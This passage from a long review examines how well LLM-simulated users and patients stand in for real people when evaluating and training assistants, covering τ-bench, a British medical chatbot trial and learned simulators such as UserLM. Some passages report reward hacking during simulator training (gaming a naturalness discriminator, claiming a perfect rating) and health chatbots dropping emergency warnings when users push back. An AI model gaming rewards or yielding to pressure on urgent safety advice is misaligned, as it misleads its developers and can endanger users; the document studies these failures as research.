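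Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy. With simulated customers, the agent solves 50 percent of the hard tasks and 90 percent of the easy ones. With real people, it solves 60 and 80 percent. Its average success rate is 70 percent in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points, because the simulation is off by 10 points at each level of difficulty.

Seshadri and colleagues used 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited about 40 people in each of nine groups. Six groups were from the United States, divided by age and by whether people described their everyday speech as Standard American English or African American Vernacular English. The other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was 50.0 percent.

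| Group | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

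The first row shows the same pattern as the invented example, this time in real data. The simulated average for speakers of Standard American English was almost exactly right, but the calibration error was 11.7 points.

The difference between the two American dialect groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details in 39.0 percent of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2 percent for the other group. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because everyone in one group was White and everyone in the other was Black. The oldest age group of African American Vernacular English speakers also had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically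 significant.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake this difference of nearly 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

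### How much of the error is luck

Seshadri and colleagues report that simulation underestimates the agent's success on the hardest tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers. Some of this gap comes from sorting the tasks by the agent's success rate in simulation, because a measured rate of 0 percent cannot be an overestimate.

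They ran every task five times with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks from each success level, from zero successes to five. If the agent's true chance of solving a task with that simulated customer is p, it fails all five runs with probability (1 − p)^5. For p = 0.3, about 17 percent of such tasks would land in the zero-success level by chance.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that the tasks' true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then the average true chance among tasks with k successes in five runs is

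(k + 1) / 7.

For k = 0 this is 14 percent, so if Seshadri and colleagues had run the same simulator again on the same three tasks, they should have expected a success rate of about 14 percent rather than 0. On this assumption, selection explains nearly half of the 31-point gap. Tasks with five successes out of five would fall to 86 percent. Averaged over the six levels, even a simulator that behaved exactly like people would have a calibration error of about 8.6 points, compared with the 15.1 that Seshadri and colleagues measured for all American participants. Selection would explain less if the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves the rest.

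It explains very little at the 60 percent level, where the formula predicts 57 percent and the agent scored 39.0 percent with people. It also doesn't explain the difference between dialect groups, since the tasks and the simulated scores were the same for both.

Under the same assumption, repeating the five runs with an unchanged prompt would move about 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level. This casts doubt on another result. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly, 11 tasks moved, which they took as a sign that estimates of difficulty are sensitive to the prompt.

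Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem. They sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all their simulators, so chance results from any one simulator matter much less. They also compared groups of people with one another and found a calibration error of 8.1 points, which is a fair standard for a simulator to meet. The simulators' errors ranged from 8.1 to 33.9 points.

### The User-Sim Index

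Zhou and colleagues combined this error with five other measures in a *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the plain average of six scores:

- **Communication style:** how long, polite and varied the customer's messages are.
- **Information pattern:** how much information the customer gives, and how early.
- **Clarification:** how often the customer sounds unsure or certain, and what kinds of questions they ask.
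- **Reaction to errors:** how often the customer shows frustration, accuses the agent or changes approach.
- **Outcome calibration:** 100 minus the calibration error in points.
- **Evaluation:** how closely the simulated customer's survey ratings match people's.

For the first four, a program counts features of the messages, mostly by matching words and patterns. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

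100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's polite messages score 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its short messages score 7. The program averages these scores within each of the four categories.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the 72.1 of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model. Four models trained to imitate users or behave like humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

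The index is a poor guide to whether a simulator gives the right success rate. Four of its six parts describe how customers write, and an extra 10 points of calibration error lowers the index by only 1.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error, 8.1 points, which matches the error between groups of people, but its index was only 60.3. Its result also weakens the "easy mode" explanation a little, since a simulator can apparently get the outcomes right while writing quite unlike a customer.

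The program that scores reactions to errors counts frustration and changes of approach in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that people would need to label the relevant messages to test the measure properly.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini's simulated customers less polite and less forthcoming on 50 tasks by changing the prompt. The new prompt asked the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

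| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customers' politeness and the amount of information they gave early on moved closer to the human figures. Their uncertainty went past the human level, and they showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration. The calibration error rose by 11 points. Correcting the most visible differences can therefore make the success rate less accurate, although this test of one prompt and one small model doesn't prove that prompting can't work.

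### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues' participants filled in a survey about the agent. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey for the same conversations and rated the experience much higher than people did. Its ratings were higher by 55 percent of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18 percent for overall performance. It rated the agent slightly lower than people did on whether it had completed the task.

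τ-bench doesn't use such ratings, because its reward comes from the database. But the participants often disagreed with the reward too. They judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those with a reward of 1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward misses much of what users care about.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from a similar result. Three people read 150 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and rated how satisfying each one was. Of the conversations rated satisfying, 57.5 percent had failed, compared with 57.3 percent of all 150. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction carries essentially no information about success.

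A customer's judgment and the reward can differ without either being wrong, because customers can't see the database. If the agent returns the wrong item and says that everything is done, the customer has good reason to be satisfied until the refund arrives. But the reward can be wrong, because it accepts only one outcome per task and some τ-bench tasks are known to be faulty. An agent can also earn the reward while breaking the policy, for instance by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from errors in the reward, researchers would have to show participants what the agent did to their orders and ask them again.

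### Ranking agents

A developer choosing between two agents may only need to know which one succeeds more often. Simulated customers can give the wrong success rates and still rank the agents correctly if the error affects both alike, as with the policies compared in CovidSim. Neither study of people on τ-bench tests whether the ranking is correct, because each had people talk to only one agent.

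A simulator's flaws may help one agent more than the other, though. Suppose agent A solves 80 percent of tasks when customers give full information at once and 50 percent when they give it in fragments. Agent B solves 75 and 65 percent. If 90 percent of simulated customers give full information, their success rates are

A: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 percent

B: 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 65 = 74 percent.

If only 40 percent of real customers do so, A's score falls to 62 percent and B's to 69 percent, which makes B the better agent even though A scored higher in the simulation.

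The most favorable evidence on ranking assistants comes from tasks other than customer service. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid participants used one of nine assistants to solve a math problem or write a document. A language model then played each participant with the same assistant, and another rated how well the assistant did. The best simulators were given a profile of the participant, with traits such as message length and how often they asked for clarification. The ratings from these simulated conversations had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.77 for math and 0.70 for writing, up from 0.61 and 0.55 without profiles. Each simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than $5 for one with a person.

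These correlations are across 27 groups, each combining an assistant with a level of difficulty or a type of document. For the ranking of the nine assistants alone, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 in math, depending on the simulator, but only between 0.17 and 0.47 in writing. One reason is that participants rated seven of the nine assistants almost equally in writing, with averages between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10. An ordinary correlation, which gives more weight to large gaps, was 0.93 for the simulator with full profiles. The simulated users could apparently pick out the two poor assistants but not order the seven good ones.

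The profiles may also have made the test too easy. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator would re-enact, and the traits included how the person expressed frustration. Someone annoyed by a bad tutor could get an irritable profile, which the simulator would then use when talking to the same tutor. This can't explain the whole result in math, because a simulator without profiles ranked the nine tutors just as well.

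Bodhwani and colleagues found the same weakness when agents performed similarly. They had 25 versions of agents talk to simulated customers, then ranked them by a language model's scores for the conversations and by the reward from the database. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, and 0.93 with a different simulator. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the scores ranked the worse agent higher in 31 percent of pairs, compared with under 1 percent for wider gaps. Among the better agents, more than half of the pairs were less than 10 points apart. Both rankings came from simulated conversations, so the study tests the scoring but can't show whether real customers would produce the same order.

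Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, made that comparison with people who had a real need. (The two lead authors named Zhou are different people.) They started with 351 sessions in which users had worked with an agent on their own projects, such as web apps and games. Six simulators re-enacted these sessions with nine agents. They ranked the agents by how the simulated users reacted to their work, then compared that ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

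Nine agents make 36 pairs. The simulator that ranked the agents best, which used Dou and colleagues' method, ordered 30 of these pairs as real users did and 6 the other way. The difference between those two numbers, divided by the number of pairs, gives the reported *Kendall's tau* of 0.67. The simulator that matched real users' general behavior most closely ordered 26 pairs as they did. The one from τ²-bench also did well on general behavior, with 82 out of 100, but scored only 33 on ranking.

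Simulators are therefore useful for broad comparisons, such as cutting twenty candidate agents down to four. Every agent meets the same customers, and a developer can test an agent's consistency by repeating each task more times than most people would agree to. Yao and colleagues found that one early agent succeeded on more than 60 percent of shop tasks on average, but had a less than 25 percent chance of solving the same task eight times in a row. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents first, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking changes. Testing with people matters most for the last few candidates, which are likely to perform similarly.

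### Finding the right failures

Developers also read failed conversations to decide what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
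| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who read only the simulated failures would work mainly on the agent's own mistakes, such as leaving out a price the customer had asked for. Most of the failures with people would remain, because they began with a misunderstanding or a forgotten request. But the experiment itself probably caused some of those failures. A participant may forget that user b63 wants a keyboard with clicky switches, whereas someone actually buying a keyboard knows what they want. Real customers probably cause fewer such failures than the participants did, though nobody has measured how many.

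*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations from the study with 451 participants to test whether simulated customers succeeded and failed on the same tasks as people, and whether their failures had the same causes. The simulators that scored highest on measures of human-like dialogue were not always the best at reproducing these outcomes.

Some failures go undetected because the simulated user accepts bad work. In one session that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues re-enacted, the user wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the logo and banner as image files. Another provided text prompts to paste into an image generator instead of the images. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

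Existing checks on simulators can miss this problem. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways and tested three earlier methods of evaluating simulators, including one adapted from SimulatorArena. Each method detected five or six of the ten. When the damage was an instruction to approve broken work, their combined scores were higher for the damaged simulator than for the original.

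## Simulated patients compared with real participants in a trial of medical chatbots

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may not know which details matter, and then has to decide what to do with the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people in Britain manage this, then repeated the test with simulated people.

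### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

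Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person did up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

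The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. Finally, they had GPT-4o play the participants, with instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, invent no symptoms, use everyday language and keep its messages fairly short. GPT-4o discussed each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations, and then answered the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
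|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People without a chatbot | about 45% | about 43% |
| Simulated participants with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The figures for people without a chatbot are approximate. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means roughly 45 percent of the control group named one. The 43 percent figure for choice of care is the average of all four groups, which did not differ significantly on that measure.

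In the real trial, chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions and no better at choosing the right care. A developer who had only the last two rows would conclude that the chatbots help, raising the share of people who name a relevant condition by about 16 points and the share who choose the right care by about 14. Simulating the control group as well wouldn't solve the problem, because GPT-4o can name a relevant condition 94.7 percent of the time without any help.

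### Where the conversations broke down

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of their conversations with people, compared with 91 to 99 percent when they received the whole scenario. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answers about half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one. Averaged over the three models, the losses are roughly

95% → 69% → 34%.

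The first drop occurs because the chatbot didn't get the information it needed or misused what it got. The second occurs because people didn't follow a correct suggestion.

To study the first drop, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario, for example, never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest.

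Two participants with the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second participant had said the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked the first participant whether theirs had started suddenly.

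The chatbots rarely asked such questions. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), Amelung, Bean and colleagues had two experts rate twelve of the longest conversations on skills expected of doctors. The chatbots were generally polite but did badly at organizing the conversation, which includes asking targeted questions at the right time. Users sometimes typed single words or changed the subject without explanation. One user asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and both times the chatbot replied that it had no information about this.

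The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

Neither problem shows up when researchers test a model without a user. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on these questions while people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

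### Why the simulated participants did better

The simulated participants chose the right care about as often as the models did alone, so the conversation seems to have barely reduced accuracy on that question. This is most likely because a language model told to describe symptoms from a text will usually report most of them, just as the simulated customers in τ-bench gave more complete information than people did.

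The simulated participants also had an advantage in judging the chatbot's suggestions, because instructing GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. If a chatbot suggests a migraine and a brain hemorrhage, GPT-4o can probably tell which fits the scenario better, whereas most people would have to guess.

The simulated participants named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone, so some information got lost. Putting the symptoms into short, simple messages may have removed useful details. But this apparently happened in different scenarios from the ones where real participants had trouble.

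### Predicting which scenarios are hard

Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a straight line to the scores for the ten scenarios,

human score = a + b × simulated score.

If b is 1, a scenario that is 10 points easier for simulated participants is on average 10 points easier for people. If b is 0, the simulated score is no help in predicting the human one. They found these values of b:

| Chatbot | Right level of care | Relevant condition |
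|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The values for level of care may make the simulation look worse than it is. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated participants chose the right care either all ten times or never. Real people disagree with one another, so b could not come close to 1. Suppose people were right 60 percent of the time on every scenario that the simulated participants always got right, and 27 percent of the time on every scenario they always got wrong. Then b would be only 0.33, even though the simulation had perfectly separated the easy scenarios from the hard ones. The intervals are also wide, because each line has only ten points.

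The three values for naming conditions are harder to explain away. All are zero or negative, although their intervals are also consistent with a weak positive relationship.

The lack of variation is itself a flaw, because about 60 different people tried each scenario with each chatbot, whereas the simulation repeated practically the same person ten times. It also makes the simulated averages look more precise than they are. Bean and colleagues give a margin of 5.6 points for the 57.3 percent average, which treats the 300 conversations as independent. For predicting performance on new scenarios, those conversations provide little more information than 30 independent ones would, which would widen the margin to about 18 points.

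### Objections to the comparison

The participants were acting out written scenarios, and it is unclear whether real patients would have done better. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to mention it, while someone paid £2.25 to read about gallstones may leave it out. But real patients don't get a written list of their symptoms, and fear may make them communicate worse. The acting can't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group, because the control group was acting too. It also doesn't justify differences between the simulated patients and the participants, because the simulation was meant to reproduce these same participants reading these same scenarios.

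The scoring of conditions is a more serious problem because it rewards long lists. If each condition on a list independently has a 34 percent chance of being correct, a list of five will include at least one correct condition 87 percent of the time. Language models tend to write long lists, which may have raised the scores of both the models alone and the simulated participants. But simulated participants also beat people by at least 13 points on the question about level of care, which allowed only one answer.

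The simulation was a fairly small addition to the trial. Bean and colleagues planned it after registering their study design, and used one model and one prompt. They adapted the prompt from what they considered the best existing work, so the simulation was a reasonable test of how researchers simulated patients at the time, but we can't infer from it how a better simulator would perform.

### Newer chatbots and real patients

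The trial used chatbots from 2024. Newer chatbots have since done better in studies of people with real symptoms, but those studies measured different things.

In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit app discussed their own symptoms with one of five randomly assigned versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before producing a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 27.6 percent more accurate. In 77.5 percent of cases, the top five diagnoses from versions that asked about standard topics from medical training included the one the person later reported receiving from a clinician.

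This is good evidence that asking questions helps with the first drop in the Oxford trial, but it is little evidence about the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not the conclusions people drew from it. Their results are therefore best compared with the 66 to 73 percent of Oxford conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. Breda and colleagues instead cite the 34.5 percent figure and attribute the fall largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users, although more than half of the fall came after the chatbot had made a correct suggestion.

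In two trials, a doctor read the chatbot's suggestions, so patients didn't have to judge them alone. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE, another Google system, before their appointments. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,069 people at two Chinese hospitals to use a chatbot or not before seeing a specialist. Consultations were 29 percent shorter for those who used it on their own.

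During development, Brodeur and colleagues refined AMIE partly through conversations with simulated patients, and Tao and colleagues used a simulated experiment to choose between two versions of their chatbot. This seems sensible, since a trial with patients followed. But Tao and colleagues tested only the version they chose on patients, so we can't tell from their trial whether it was the better one.

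### Newer simulated patients

Developers of simulated patients have recognized some of the same flaws. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little variety as the most common. *VeriSim* (2026) adds noise to what the patient communicates, and the simulator in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes symptoms more vaguely.

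Researchers have mostly tested these improvements by asking experts whether the patients seem realistic. In *Think Like a Doctor*, three physicians preferred the vaguer patient in 46 percent of 41 dialogues and the original in 24 percent, but their agreement was close to chance. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026) found that people trying to identify simulated patients' answers did worse than chance. This is strong face validity, but the Oxford trial's results depended on what people left out and which advice they ignored, and a reader can't judge either from a plausible answer.

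Some checks reward behavior that makes simulated patients less like real participants. In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, medical students rated a simulated patient above trained volunteers for sticking to the case script, 4.32 to 4.08. The Oxford participants failed partly because they didn't stick to their scripts. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) compared a detailed simulation of psychiatric patients with a simpler one. Experts noticed errors in 4 of 30 interviews with the detailed patients and 16 of 30 with the simpler ones. Their first diagnosis was right in 29 interviews with the detailed patients and 24 with the simpler ones. Patients who are easier to diagnose are useful for teaching, but those in the Oxford simulation were already too easy to help.

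None of these checks compares how well a chatbot does with simulated patients and with real ones, so they can't show whether better simulators have closed the gap. Part of the reason is that privacy rules make real conversations hard to obtain, which is why *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses dialogues with people playing patients as its standard.

A simulator can expose a dangerous failure even if it can't predict how often the failure happens. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people use on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya. The researchers modeled their simulated users on real ones, and local experts reviewed the simulations until they found them representative. Because simulated users are too cooperative by default, the researchers instructed them to push back and play down their symptoms. The chatbots recognized emergencies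 at first but backed down. One agreed with a simulated user who was 32 weeks pregnant that reduced movement by the baby "can be normal", when she needed immediate care. Developers should fix this failure even if it is rare, but they would need real conversations to learn how many users get a chatbot to drop its warning.

Developers could use the Oxford data to test newer simulators directly. Bean and colleagues published their scenarios and conversations, and Llama 3's weights are public, so anyone can still run it. A developer could have a new simulator discuss the ten scenarios with Llama 3, then check whether the simulator leaves out the same symptoms and ignores the same suggestions as the participants did. The main risk is that a recent model may have been trained on the scenarios and their answers, so a good result would need to be confirmed with new scenarios and new participants.

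## Assistants trained against role-played users and against users learned from real conversations

The simulated customers of τ-bench and the simulated patients in the Oxford trial were mostly role-played, and they communicated much better than people do. An obvious remedy is to train the simulator on what people type to chatbots. Those studies tested AI systems without training them, but researchers have since trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users to see whether the choice of user changes the assistant.

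### Building a learned user

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built a learned user called UserLM from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. After removing near-duplicates, they had 384,336 conversations in English. They prepared them in three steps:

1. GPT-4o read each conversation and summarized the user's goal in general terms, without the details.
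2. The researchers reversed the usual training task. Given the goal and the conversation so far, the model had to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
3. After the assistant's last reply, the model had to produce a special marker that ends the conversation.

Developers need to give the simulator a summary of the goal to steer it towards the tasks they want to test. The summary has to leave out some details, because a simulator given all of them just copies them out.

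Naous and colleagues started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't yet had the training that turns it into a helpful assistant. Starting from a finished assistant gave worse predictions of what users write. They measured this with *perplexity*,

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(x_i | everything before x_i)),

where x_1 to x_N are the word fragments that real users typed and P is the probability the model gave to each. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely fragments. On conversations from another collection, UserLM's larger version reached 7.4, while the best of the models that Naous and colleagues had not trained reached 20.8.

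UserLM also behaved more like a user than GPT-4o did. An AI-text detector put the probability that UserLM's opening messages were human at 80 percent on average, compared with 90 percent for real users' messages and 3 percent for GPT-4o's. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, slipped back into the assistant's role and answered its own question about 60 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for UserLM.

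Naous and colleagues then had both simulators ask a GPT-4o assistant for help with 65 math and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6 percent with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4 percent with UserLM, and they call the lower score a more realistic estimate. That is plausible, but no people did these tasks for comparison, so the lower score may not be more accurate. UserLM left out more of the task information than GPT-4o did and added its own demands far more often (43.8 against 1.1 percent), such as telling the assistant not to use Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. Real users also omit information and add demands, but the experiment can't show whether they do so as often as UserLM.

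### Gaming a measure of naturalness

UserLM's tendency to wander off the task led to a successor in October 2026. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, first trained a model to imitate WildChat users, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Here the simulator was the policy in training, and its reward for a conversation was

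quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies out its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's detailed wishes that the simulator's messages convey. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation once every wish has come up and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon. Naturalness is 1 if a *discriminator*, a small model trained to tell real users from simulated ones, rates the conversation as more likely real than simulated.

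In early experiments, Gul and colleagues trained the discriminator only once. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was earning the maximum naturalness reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. They therefore began retraining the discriminator every 25 steps on the latest conversations from the simulator, which became UserLM-2.0.

| Simulator | Conversations that pass as natural | Valid conversations |
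|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no naturalness reward | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real conversations | 100% | 80.2% |

A valid conversation passes as natural, has a quality score of 1, covers at least 80 percent of the user's wishes and ends properly. Using the fixed discriminator was worse than having no naturalness reward.

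The 71.8 percent comes from a lenient test, though, because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors rates it at least 50 percent likely to be human. One of the three was a new discriminator trained to recognize the simulator under test. It rated UserLM-2.0's conversations 9 percent likely to be human on average, down from 25 percent before reinforcement learning, while real conversations averaged 96 percent. Retraining the discriminator stopped the crudest trick, but the simulator's conversations still had patterns that a new detector could easily learn to spot.

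Other teams met the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a language model compare each simulated reply with what the real user had written. It gave a score s from 1 to 7, with higher scores if the simulated reply seemed more likely to be the real one. The reward was

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

They capped s at 5 because in early runs the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real person's. The cap may not have fully prevented this. When people had to pick which of two chat replies the real user had written, they chose the simulated one 57 percent of the time (±5 points). A perfect imitation would be chosen 50 percent of the time, which was the result on Reddit discussions.

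In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator called OSim on 21.4 million interactions from 62 sources, then used reinforcement learning on 23 tasks. In one task, simulated characters raised their scores by announcing mid-conversation that their relationship deserved a perfect rating. This happened in 20 to 25 percent of cases until the researchers added a penalty. When the judge subtracted points for errors, replies became as short as "I'm fine", which left little to get wrong.

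### How much of real behavior simulators cover

A simulator can write convincing messages and still imitate only a few kinds of user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 simulators for this problem. For each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, the researchers gave the simulators the real user's goal and let them talk to an assistant. A language model then described how each real or simulated user had behaved, including how they made requests, responded to the assistant and gave background information. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behavior. People shown two descriptions from one cluster and one from another picked out the odd one 87 percent of the time, so the clusters seem to group behavior in a way people recognize.

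If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, then

Σ P(c) × log(P(c) / Q(c))

is large when the simulator misses behavior that is common among real users. Swapping P and Q gives a number that is large when the simulator invents behavior that real users seldom show. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their average and so picks up both faults. It is 0 when the distributions are identical.

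| Simulated users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-Opinion (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B, mixed at random | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Every simulator differed from real users much more than real users differed from one another. In coding, Gemini failed to reproduce the terse, businesslike users who gave orders, and invented friendly ones who said hello, goodbye and thank you. In writing, UserLM-8B came closest to real users, but its training data overlap with the test conversations, so Mehri and colleagues advise caution about its results.

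Mixing two simulators helped when they behaved differently, but most of them behaved similarly. In 30 percent of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, less than half the divergence between the best simulator and real users. A developer who trains an assistant with one role-played user and tests it with another may therefore be testing it against nearly the same behavior. UserLM-8B, a learned user, differed most from the others, so learned users are more informative for such a test.

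### One assistant, four training partners

Perplexity, detectors and clusters all measure how a simulator writes or behaves. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes judging a simulator by how much people like an assistant trained with it.

They trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and varied only the simulated user. All four users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

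| Training partner | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-played user | Its own | A general model told to act as a user |
| Role-played user with real openings | A real WildChat user's | The same |
| Role-played user with personas | A real WildChat user's | The same, with a randomly chosen persona |
| Learned user | A real WildChat user's | A model trained on WildChat users' messages |

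The basic version matters most in practice because developers usually choose it when they train assistants with simulated users. Its instructions already call for vague early requests, little effort and occasional mistakes. The personas add an impatient user, one who asks for things the assistant can't do, and one who mistypes about every fifth word.

Each simulated user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see, and the conversation lasted at most five turns. Two language models then read the whole conversation, including the hidden goal, and rated from 0 to 10 how helpful the assistant had been. Their average was the reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, ran five conversations from each starting point and compared their rewards. In its standard form, it gives conversation i the weight

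A_i = (r_i − mean of the five rewards) / (standard deviation of the five rewards),

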